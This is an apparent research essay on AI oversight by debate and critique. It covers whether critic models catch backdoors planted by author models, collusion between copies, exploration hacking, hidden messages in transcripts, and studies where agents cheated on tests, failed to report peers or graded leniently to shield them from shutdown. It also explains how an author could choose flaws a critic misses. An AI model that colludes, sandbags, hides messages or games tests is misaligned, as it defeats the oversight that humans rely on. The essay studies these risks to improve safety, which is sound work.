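A small bonus encourages the author to leave out the damaging fact, while a large one encourages it to write worse code so that it has more to disclose. A bonus of 3 happens to work here, but to choose it the developer would have to know how good a hidden backdoor looks and how much disclosing it would reveal, which is the kind of information the overseer lacked to begin with.

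William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a way to keep the two rewards from conflicting. The overseer scores the work before reading the explanation but remembers every explanation from earlier rounds, and it gives a bonus only for information it didn't already have. The first time the author plants a backdoor and discloses it, the author gets the 9 for the work and the bonus for the disclosure. If it uses the same trick again, the overseer recognises it, scores the work 0 and gives no bonus. Since training treats each round separately, the author gains nothing by saving its disclosures for later.

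This improves on the simple bonus because explaining a trick honestly no longer lowers the author's score for using it. Saunders himself lists the scheme's weaknesses. The author earns the full reward for each kind of explanation only once, so it has few chances to learn how to explain. There may also be a period when the author can carry out a deception but cannot yet explain it well, and nobody can detect the problem then. Finally, the scheme needs explanations that help the overseer with a whole class of tricks, but knowing about one backdoor may not help much with the next.

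### Universality

If an author can exploit gaps in the overseer's knowledge, the overseer should know everything the author knows. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define this standard, calling an overseer *universal* if it is at least as well informed as any author on every question.

The developer finds out what the overseer believes by asking it. The author may not answer honestly, so the definition counts any belief that someone could reasonably infer from how the author works. A chess program never states that a line of play wins for Black, but its moves may make sense only if it has somehow worked that out. The overseer has to match all such beliefs, including those the author never states.

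The essay then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to *dominate* another. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for the author's and 𝔼 for those of the developer who has to trust one of them. The overseer dominates the author if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)]$$

for every bounded quantity *X* and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. For example, let *X* be 1 if the payment code leaks card numbers and 0 if it doesn't. The developer learns that the overseer puts the chance of a leak at 2%, while the author's inner workings imply 90%. If the equation holds, the developer still believes 2%, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the author to 90%. If the developer would move towards 90%, the author knows something the overseer doesn't, and the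 overseer is not universal.

No fixed overseer can dominate every author, since there could always be a more sophisticated author. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the author and hopes that it needs to be only slightly more powerful. In the discussion he says the aim is for a system with a budget of *kn* to dominate the same kind of system with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. No constant factor was enough in the oracle model, but in the practical version of universality the overseer can also use the author as a hint. For instance, two debaters might train alongside the author and share its weights and internal activity throughout, which would give the overseer something like the query log.

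An equally capable critic that reads only the finished work has neither the extra budget nor the hint. Christiano concedes that an author could trick even a universal overseer with both by luck, if the author acted on an assumption that the overseer sensibly rejected and the assumption turned out to be true. He thinks none of the practical designs he lists would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism. He is most worried about computations that "just work", such as the stock-market program, because there may be no clear argument for them that anyone could find. He also calls his definition of universality preliminary and leaves it unclear which ways of inferring an author's beliefs count as reasonable.

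### Rare detection with a large penalty

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests that a critic that catches deception only occasionally may be enough if the penalty is large. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is.

Suppose an author gains *g* from a deception that succeeds and loses *L* if the critic catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Deception doesn't pay if

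$$(1-p)g - pL < 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad L > \frac{(1-p)g}{p}$$

If the gain is 1 and the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 999. In a library of 1,000 books, an overseer would have that chance if it compared each essay with one book picked at random, provided it recognises the source when it sees it. If the author blends two books and the overseer has to see both to notice, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the penalty has to exceed 499,499 if the overseer checks one pair at random.

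This helps an equally capable critic, which now needs only some chance of finding each deception rather than having to find most of them. In principle the method even works on the oracle model, where the overseer can guess *z* at random, though the penalty would have to exceed about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

A penalty can influence an author only if the author knows about it. Saunders assumes that the author models its rewards correctly, but AI systems trained by trial and error learn mostly from rewards they receive. If the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, an author that cheats 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never being caught, and each success trains it to cheat more. If the penalty is 2,000, the author loses about 1 point on average each time it cheats. To estimate an average to within *ε*, a learner needs roughly Var(*R*)/*ε*² examples, where Var(*R*) is the variance of the reward. The author would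 therefore have to cheat about 16,000 times to estimate its average loss to within half a point. If the chance of detection were 1 in a million, and the penalty were raised to keep the average loss the same, it would have to cheat about 16 million times.

A developer could show the author prepared examples of cheating followed by the penalty. The author might then learn only that those tricks are dangerous. An author that can reason about its situation could work out without any examples that other tricks are dangerous too, but only if it believes the penalty is real and cares about avoiding it.

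False alarms are a more serious obstacle here than in ordinary code review. With a penalty of 2,000 and a reward of 1 for honest work, an honest author loses on average if the critic wrongly flags more than one piece of work in 2,001. So the critic may miss 999 deceptions out of 1,000 but must almost never accuse an honest author. Saunders warns that if the critic also accepts arbitrary text as evidence, some strings might convince the overseer that good work is forbidden.

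Honest authors would become cautious in unhelpful ways too. Saunders imagines an author choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. The author might accidentally repeat something from the large literature on Shakespeare, so it writes about the blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more useful to the developer. An author that is unsure whether something is forbidden also has a reason to do it in the way that is hardest to detect.

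Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty for each action to the chance of detecting it. He accepts that nobody knows this chance exactly and would use a cautious lower estimate. But a developer might set the penalty at 2,000, assuming that the critic catches at least one deception in 1,000. If the author then finds a trick that the critic catches only once in 3,000 tries, cheating earns the author a third of a point on average.

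A developer could estimate the critic's catch rate by planting flaws and counting how many it finds, but the estimate would cover only the hiding places the developer thought of. The catch rate for encrypted messages hidden in cat pictures is so close to zero that no usable penalty would be large enough to deter deception.

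## The view that a peer may see the deception and not report it

A critic that has found a planted flaw may prefer not to report it. If it shares the author's aims, or has its own reason to let the work through, making it more capable does not help the judge.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an extreme version of this view in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that any group of sufficiently intelligent systems can probably act as a single agent, even if people believe they have set the systems against each other. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through. If the checker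 can confirm this commitment by working out how the designer reasons, without the two exchanging any messages, it gains more from approving a dangerous design than from reporting it.

Yudkowsky says that minds at the human level cannot verify each other's commitments in this way, so his argument doesn't predict that today's code reviewers will collude with today's coding agents. But copies of one model might need less intelligence to collude. A reviewer that is a copy of the coding agent can predict the agent by asking what it would do in the agent's place. If it would plant a flaw and count on the reviewer to keep quiet, it knows that the agent expects it to keep quiet. Two copies make evenly matched debaters, but on this view they are also the pair most likely to collude.

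Christiano replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky pays too much attention to what the AIs want. He argued that a developer doesn't have to convince a critic that objecting is in its interest, because the developer can use training to search until it finds a critic that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, and reinforce that behaviour. Christiano also accused Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that AIs will cooperate and the claim that nothing people can verify and train for will work as a check on them, when Yudkowsky's conclusion needs both to be true.

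### What a zero-sum reward can and cannot do

In a zero-sum debate, a critic should have no incentive to collude. If the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, a critic that keeps quiet about a deception gets −1 when it could have had 1. No agreement can leave both sides with more, because their points add up to zero however the debate ends.

That reasoning covers only the points. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write an AI's overall objective as

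$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

where Φ is its success at the task, Ψ is how well the exchange serves some other aim, and λ is how much the AI cares about that aim compared with success. In the example, the critic does better by staying silent if silence adds more than 2 to λΨ. A developer could raise the number of points at stake. But once training ends there may be no points to win, and then even a slight preference for the author's success is enough to keep the critic quiet.

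Christiano answers that training doesn't have to outweigh the critic's other aims, because it changes the critic. If the critic exposes a deception in one game out of a thousand, then 100,000 games contain about a hundred successful objections for training to reinforce. But many training methods compare the result of each attempt with the average for similar attempts, so if a critic loses the same way every time, they have no better attempt to reinforce. Researchers call it *exploration hacking* when a model avoids a strategy during training so that training cannot reinforce it. Christiano's reply is therefore convincing for a critic that sometimes exposes a deception, but much less so for one that never does.

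Before its first debate, a critic might also have learned not to attack other AIs. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) note in *Avalon-M1* that DeepSeek trained one of its recent models with a reward for the team's result and a bonus for collaboration. It is unclear whether such habits would survive a long period of debate training, but they might survive a short one, particularly if the debates look very different from the critic's later work.

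### What a safety case based on debate has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. They consider the danger that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

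Buhl and colleagues claim that training has brought the debaters close to a point where neither could do noticeably better by changing its behaviour. A truce between author and critic would violate this condition, since the critic could win more often by breaking it. They therefore need to show that the models aren't passing up large rewards, which they call an exploration guarantee. They don't have to define scheming or prove that the models have no hidden aims, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to get a robust exploration guarantee.

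One of their suggestions is to hold the author fixed and train the critic further against it. If the author's reward hardly falls, they count this as evidence that the author was not exploration hacking. If the author suddenly starts losing, the critic had been failing to make good objections, either because it couldn't find them or because it chose not to use them. A small fall is less reassuring about the critic, which may have kept holding back during the extra training.

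Honesty also has to be the winning strategy. The debate format must prevent a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the error. Human verdicts must also be reliable on most questions. Buhl and colleagues worry that the model standing in for the human judges might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters, in which case the critic could object and still lose.

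Buhl and colleagues propose that training continue throughout deployment. Developers would use debate to assess every answer and action, and regularly retrain the models on the same reward. This can work only if the few bad actions an agent might take between updates can't cause a disaster. A more thoroughly trained checker would also debate the finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. Suppose each debate has a 20% chance of passing a false paper. If the failures are independent, ten debates will all pass it about once in ten million times. But if the debaters are copies that let the paper through for the same reason, ten debates may be little better than one. Buhl and colleagues discuss a related danger, that separate runs of the agent could coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system. They conclude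 that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, which use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Work on AI has tended to use safety cases to justify a system that developers have already built. This matters for collusion because a developer who discovers it after training has fewer ways to remove it.

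### Honest arguments that serve another aim

Holland and colleagues argue that even if debate produces honest debaters and correct verdicts, a debater can still use the exchange for another purpose, because there is usually more than one honest way to win. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove its case with true evidence while favouring whatever evidence points to poor maintenance.

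Their mathematical model uses an existing form of debate about long calculations that involve chance. At each step, the author reports the probability that the next digit is a 1 rather than a 0. An honest cross-examiner can accept the figure or dispute it. If the cross-examiner disputes it, the judge estimates the probability by sampling, and the author loses the debate if the reported figure is too far from that estimate. The permitted error depends on a number *d*, which is larger for calculations more sensitive to small mistakes. With *d* = 150, the lowest value in the model, the judge rejects a disputed figure that differs from the sampled one by 1/600 or more.

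An author with a hidden message moves every figure slightly up or slightly down, depending on the message. Holland and colleagues prove that a shift Δ smaller than 1/(16*d*), or 1/2,400 here, hardly affects the author's chance of winning. Under some further assumptions, the amount the transcript reveals about the message grows at least in proportion to

$$h \cdot \min(1, \Delta^2 T)$$

where *h* is how uncertain the message was beforehand, in bits, and *T* is the number of steps. The author is in effect tossing a very slightly biased coin, so one toss reveals almost nothing but millions of tosses reveal the direction of the bias. With a shift of almost 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps.

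As a partial remedy, they also let the cross-examiner dispute the average error over the last *W* steps. This catches a constant shift as small as 1/(*d*√*W*), so a window of 256 steps catches a shift of 1/2,400. An author using that shift now wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased author with a true claim still wins at least three in five. However, the judge has to do more checking, and an author could keep the average error close to zero by alternating the direction of the shift on a schedule known to an accomplice.

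The result is theoretical, and it concerns what a reader could learn from a transcript, not whether a judge would be misled. It also isn't a model of collusion, because the cross-examiner is honest. But a critic can similarly choose among honest arguments. Suppose the payment code contains an ordinary rounding bug as well as the line that copies card numbers. The critic can truthfully report only the rounding bug, convince the judge that the code isn't ready and collect its reward. The author then fixes the bug but leaves the other line in place. A developer could reduce this risk by rewarding the critic for the seriousness of what it finds, or by starting a new debate after every repair, but both remedies depend on the critic eventually reporting the line it would rather not mention.

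### Whether current models report each other

In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave models an opportunity to report or shield others without telling them to shield anyone. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) set up 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that sent scripted messages. Every agent had a coding task in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. In a third of the teams, the scripted member announced that it had cheated and that everyone does it. Nobody had asked the agents to review this member's work.

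Claude Opus 5.5 told the user about the cheating in 90% of its final reports, or 97% when the agents knew that a human auditor was reading the team chat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87% of its reports either way. The other five models did so in at most 20%. So models that are all fairly close to the frontier differ greatly in how willing they are to report a peer. Knowing about the auditor made no reliable difference overall.

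The low reporting rates have different causes. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed. Agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash opened about 96% of the scripted messages, so most of them knew about the cheating, but they seldom or never reported it. Almost all the Gemini agents had also cheated, whereas the Claude agents never did. An agent that has cheated may see nothing to report, or may want to avoid drawing attention to itself, even if it has no wish to protect its peer.

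The confession also influenced some agents' behavior. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the scripted member said nothing, 98% after the confession, and 45% when the scripted member said it had reported the faulty test honestly. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following the team's established practice. A critic that starts with no sympathy for the author may therefore gain some by reading the author's explanation of why a shortcut is normal.

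Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, with one reward shared by the whole team, which is close to the opposite of a zero-sum game. At intervals during training, they tested the model in a scenario based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents had coordinated over an improvised message board and none had alerted a human. In the scenario, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. No agent joined at any stage of training, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the people in charge fell from 77% early in training to 20% and then to 0%. For most of that time, agents still considered reporting in their written reasoning in at least 97% of runs.

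As reporting outside the team fell, the agents reviewed each other's work more often, and the share of task attempts that included a review rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this, and they had no comparable model trained to work alone. Reporting also fell and did not recover in a scenario about AIs taking control from humans. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, it fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered fully and then slipped to 53%, with no significant change overall. Each figure comes from only 30 runs per stage of training.

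Concern for what will happen to the author can also affect a critic's judgement. In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, which repeats and extends an earlier study, models graded work that deserved to fail, knowing that a low grade would lead to the shutdown of the AI agent that produced it. Without any instruction to be lenient, all five models in the main replication favoured the other agent in their evaluations, more so when records described it as a good colleague. When the researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job, four models showed about as much leniency. This is evidence against a special loyalty between AIs, but the critic's report is wrong whatever the motive. The work was poor rather than deceptive, so a critic might be less lenient about theft.

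A developer could at least avoid telling the critic which AI wrote the work and what will happen to that AI. That would remove some reasons for leniency, although a critic that is a copy of the author may still recognise its own style.

### How to tell silence from failure to see

Ozer and colleagues' logs show whether the critic opened the evidence, which is the simplest check. This works well when the evidence is a confession in a chat. When it is four thousand lines of code, a log can show that the critic opened the file but not that it understood the relevant line.

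A critic's written reasoning can give more evidence of what it saw. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions to protect a peer, a classifier in *Peer preservation in LLMs* labelled 99% of the transcripts as showing that the model noticed the conflict and justified its choice. If a critic's reasoning mentions a flaw that its report omits, the critic has plainly seen the flaw. But a critic may also have seen a flaw that its reasoning doesn't mention, because models can leave things out of their reasoning. In Zarov and colleagues' last test of the cyberattack scenario, only 70% of runs contained any reasoning about alerting humans. The agents may have stopped considering it or stopped writing it down.

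An experimenter can test this without relying on the critic's own account by planting the same flaw in two reviews and changing only the consequences of reporting it. Suppose a critic reports the flaw in 80% of reviews when it believes a stranger wrote the code as an exercise, but in 50% when it believes that a report will shut down a copy of itself. The code is equally hard to read in both cases, so the 30-point difference comes from what the critic is willing to report. The 20% it fails to report even in the first case is ambiguous, because the critic may have missed the flaw or may be staying silent in both conditions. Training the critic on similar flaws, with a reward for each one it finds, may help distinguish these explanations. If a handful of examples raises its score sharply, it probably had the skill already. If the score stays low, the critic may lack the skill or may be exploration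 hacking.

Tests for collusion also need innocent comparison groups that resemble colluding ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes tests of a monitor that watches a group of AI agents reach a decision while some of them secretly cooperate. The innocent groups include agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. Most of the colluders were instructed to collude, but in one test the researchers trained the goal into the model instead. A monitor that recognises instructed colluders may only have learned to recognise the effects of the instruction, and a critic that shares the aims of the AI it reviews could collude without being instructed to.

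## Whether models judge work better than they produce it

Most arguments that an AI critic can detect deception depend on models judging work better than they produce it. Tests on honest errors can show whether this is true. They are easier to interpret than tests on deception, because the author isn't hiding anything and the critic has no reason to withhold what it finds.

### Producing, recognising and explaining

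In 2022, William Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI introduced the comparison of G, D and C in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their study comes close to the strictest kind of equal capability because they trained a single model both to write answers and to criticise them. They expected the critic to have whatever knowledge the author had of mistakes in an answer.

G is the average quality of the model's answers. For D and C, the model writes two answers to each question. For D, the researchers then take the answer that the model rates less likely to have a flaw; for C, they take the one whose stated flaw a person judges less serious. This is *best-of-N selection* with N = 2.

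If a model gets 60% of its sums right and tries each sum twice, both answers will be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. The other 48% of the time, one answer is right and the other is wrong, and only then does it matter which one the model picks.

| Way of choosing | Mixed pairs in which it finds the right answer | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| At random (G) | 1/2 | 60% |
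| The model's own rating (D) | 3/4 | 72% |
| Flaws the model can state (C) | 2/3 | 68% |
| An answer key | all | 84% |

D is 12 points above G, so the model's ratings improve on its typical answer. C is 4 points below D because the model sometimes rates the wrong answer lower but can't state a flaw that a person accepts.

A model can be better at spotting flawed work (D) than at describing the flaws (C) without knowing what the flaws are. Saunders and his colleagues note that a model rating summaries might recognise one contractor's writing style and guess that this person makes more mistakes. That critic could correctly suspect a summary but have nothing useful to tell the judge.

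They tested summaries of one aspect of a text and several artificial tasks. D and C were higher than G except where a model couldn't do the task at all. D was higher than C for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model chooses true or false for each of several variables to satisfy a list of conditions. C was higher than D for adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words and answering multiple-choice reading questions.

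Saunders and colleagues think C was higher on those three tasks because the critic had help. In the addition task, for example, a criticism names a wrong digit and gives the correct one, and a program that knows the answer discards false criticisms. Wrong guesses therefore don't lower the critic's score, whereas nobody corrects the model's ratings when the researchers measure D. They suspect that D would be higher if the model had to judge its own criticisms, but they didn't test this.

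They see this help as an advantage of keeping a person involved, but it depends on the person being able to check the criticism. Confirming that a forty-page research plan rests on a bad assumption is much harder than confirming that a digit is wrong.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The gap between D and C stayed about the same at every size, which suggests that even the largest model could detect flaws that it did not state. Still, its criticisms helped people find more faults. People working alone found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, while people who could also read eight of the model's own criticisms found fault with 78%, though many of the extra faults were minor.

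### A critic trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT using bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug as if they had found it in review, then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that ranking was easier because the contractor had inserted the bug and already knew what a good criticism should mention.

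The contractors could try their bugs on ChatGPT and later on an early version of CriticGPT, but not on the finished version. The researchers asked them to keep only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three tries. Although the researchers did not strictly enforce this, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, as expected, because someone had already found each of them. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, and one version learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them.

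The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a criticism to read, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, but finding bad answers is much of a critic's purpose.

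CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than human reviewers did. Critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones too, so training a critic to invent fewer may make it miss some real bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

A further test by McAleese and colleagues complicates the idea that a critic first suspects a flaw and then locates it. They trained another set of models only to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A company that sent a critic only suspicious-looking code would therefore miss some bugs it could have found.

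### Whether a model notices its own mistakes

A model may know enough to correct a mistake but leave it alone because the mistake is in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by showing models the same error in two places. Sometimes it was in the user's message, and sometimes Tsui inserted it into the model's own unfinished reply. He then calculated a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

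Here *P*<sub>own</sub> is how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and *P*<sub>user</sub> is how often it does so when the error is in the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28.4% of its own has a blind spot of 64.5%.

That was also the average for the 14 open models Tsui tested, none of which reasons at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

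Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary models' training examples, which almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Examples written by reasoning models often do, so newer models presumably have a smaller blind spot. To try to reduce the blind spot, a developer can also start a new session in which the work appears to come from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this, though it does not measure the blind spot directly.

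This seems encouraging for a critic that is a copy of the author, since it normally reads the work as someone else's. But the models had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had made on their own as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have known enough to catch some of the rest, but a fresh copy probably can't catch many mistakes that come from something neither it nor the author understands.

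*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that this problem grows as models improve. It treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction. If so, a better model will make fewer careless slips, but a copy of it will be less able to correct the mistakes that remain. Rechecking can also introduce errors. *Cross-Context Review* cites earlier studies in which models without outside feedback sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

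### Whether models favour their own writing

A critic may also judge work leniently because it resembles the critic's own. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above that of other models. *UDA* (2025) compares the ratings models give their own answers with the ratings other judges give those answers. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the bias ranges from −38% to +90%. Because some models underrate themselves, a developer has to measure the bias of the critic it plans to use.

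Models seem to favour their own text partly because they recognise it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes an earlier finding that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Hiding the author's name might strengthen this bias in large models. *UDA* cites research in which large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when real names were shown, while smaller models did the opposite.

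Labels can influence a judge whether or not it recognises the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling work as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in both directions. A developer could try several labels on the same work and distrust a critic whose verdict changes with the label. The developer could also have a third model reword the author's description, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats writing style and the data used in later training as two factors that might reduce self-preference.

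Self-preference is a smaller problem for a code reviewer than these figures may suggest. Many of the measurements record which of two answers a judge prefers, and a critic that prefers prose written by a copy of itself may still notice that a line of code is wrong. The bias probably matters most when the critic has to decide whether to give the author the benefit of the doubt.

### How much newer models gain from checking

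Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the generation–verification gap with 37 models and nine sets of problems. One model, the solver, keeps answering a problem until another, the verifier, accepts an answer. They define

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Imagine a solver that gets 60 answers right out of 100. If the verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, its precision is 54/70, or 77%, and the gain is 17 points. If it accepts 32 of the wrong ones, precision falls to 54/86, or 63%, and the gain is only 3 points.

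A verifier's accuracy alone can be misleading. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is also 95% accurate, but its gain is zero.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from having another model of the same family check them, and most from having a model of a different family do so. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

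Self-checking added almost nothing for the strongest reasoning models in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has probably already missed any mistake left in its solution once, so it is less likely to find it on another check.

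This may explain why reports about model size conflict. Song and colleagues found that the gap from self-checking grew with the amount of computation used in initial training. They studied older models that had not gone through later training, and Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from self-checking in older models. Lu and colleagues tested no models with more than 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest models now in use.

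The gap between judging and producing also depends on the task. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems, although self-checking helped little on any task. On factual questions, earlier researchers had found no gap when they tested a Qwen-2 model on Natural Questions, a standard question set. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control how often a model saw each one, and found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure. Presumably a model that has hardly seen a fact can neither state nor recognise it, while one that has seen it many times can do both.

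Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation OpenAI's Codex code reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs in their test. It caught fewer in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model, than in code written by humans, and this difference grew when the reviewer had less computation. Because the test used bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, it could not measure how many bugs such reviewers never find.

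### When judging is harder than producing

People can often do something well but can't explain what is wrong when someone else does it badly. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a person who smiles well in photographs but can't say why another person's smile looks false. *The Future of Facts* cites research in which models were also better at producing work than at verifying it, though on tasks other than factual recall.

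CriticGPT's developers found something similar with difficult programming-competition problems. They gave contractors 20 minutes to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one without running the code. An early critic's comments on both solutions did not significantly help them.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. ChatGPT had produced correct solutions to these problems only after a great many attempts, whereas the critic wrote one criticism of each solution. The result therefore doesn't show that a critic given as much computation would fail. It also means that two copies of a model may not be equally capable in practice if one works for much longer.

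### From honest errors to deception

Results on honest errors don't reliably predict how often a critic will find a flaw that an author has hidden, and they may understate a copy's ability to recognise one. A planted flaw is more like the errors Tsui inserted than the models' own mistakes, because its author knows it is wrong. It also hasn't survived an honest attempt to correct the work, as the mistakes in a Qwen3 solution probably have. Strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own work for honest errors, but this alone is not evidence that a copy would miss a backdoor.

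However, the author can also use its own reviewing skill to choose a flaw that the critic will miss. Even if a copy catches nine planted flaws in ten, an author that considers 22 unrelated flaws has about a 90% chance of thinking of at least one that the copy would miss. This unrealistically assumes that the author can predict the review perfectly. But the contractors wrote subtler bugs when they could test them on a critic, and a copy of the critic should predict its reviews better than a contractor with three tries.

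A critic from another model family would be harder for the author to predict, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it would also catch more honest errors. But it would be less likely to have the specialised knowledge the author used to create the flaw. A developer that can run two reviews may do better using one copy of the author and one critic from another family than using two copies.

A critic's precision at finding errors doesn't carry over to deception either, because deception is probably much rarer than error. If a critic flags 90% of sabotaged code changes and 5% of sound ones, about 95% of its reports are correct when half of the changes are sabotaged, but fewer than 2% are correct when one change in a thousand is. An engineer who has dismissed fifty false reports may then dismiss the true one.

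Saunders and colleagues included some summaries that people had written to mislead, with flaws that would take readers a long time to find. The model was better at telling these from honest summaries when it rated them directly than when it relied on its own written criticisms, even if it wrote many and used the best one. The criticisms still helped people, who found the intended flaw 45% of the time with them and 27% without.

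## Whether a critic can locate a flaw in a long argument

An author can know that its conclusion is false without knowing which step of its argument is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described this problem in 2020 after it came up in debates between people, and they called such arguments *obfuscated*. A critic that could read all the author's instructions, drafts and reasoning still wouldn't find the error, because the author never knew where it was. This differs from plagiarism or sabotage, where the author knows which book it copied or which line it changed.

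Even a critic that knows an argument is flawed loses the debate if it can't locate the flaw, because the judge assumes that an argument is sound unless the critic shows a flaw in it. The critic can truthfully say that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so a judge who accepted this objection would have to reject every long argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much either, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

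### How an author hides an error from itself

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose an author wants to defend a false claim *F*. It picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as either side can tell, and asserts two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together, *A* and "if *A*, then *F*" imply *F*, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. If *A* is true, only the second is false. If *A* is false, only the first is, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The author can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time, which gives four assertions, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, still with one false, and neither side knows which.

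They also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes. Suppose the author claims that the number has no prime factors smaller than itself. If it had any, at least one would be no larger than its square root, so the author makes two claims, that there is no prime factor up to some number *X* and that there is none between *X* and the square root. It chooses *X* so that the smaller of the two primes is about equally likely to be in either range.

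The critic can prove that one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which. If it always could, it could find the factor in about a thousand rounds of halving, and so solve a problem that neither side can solve. The author can make the same objection to the critic's proof, that one of its steps must be wrong.

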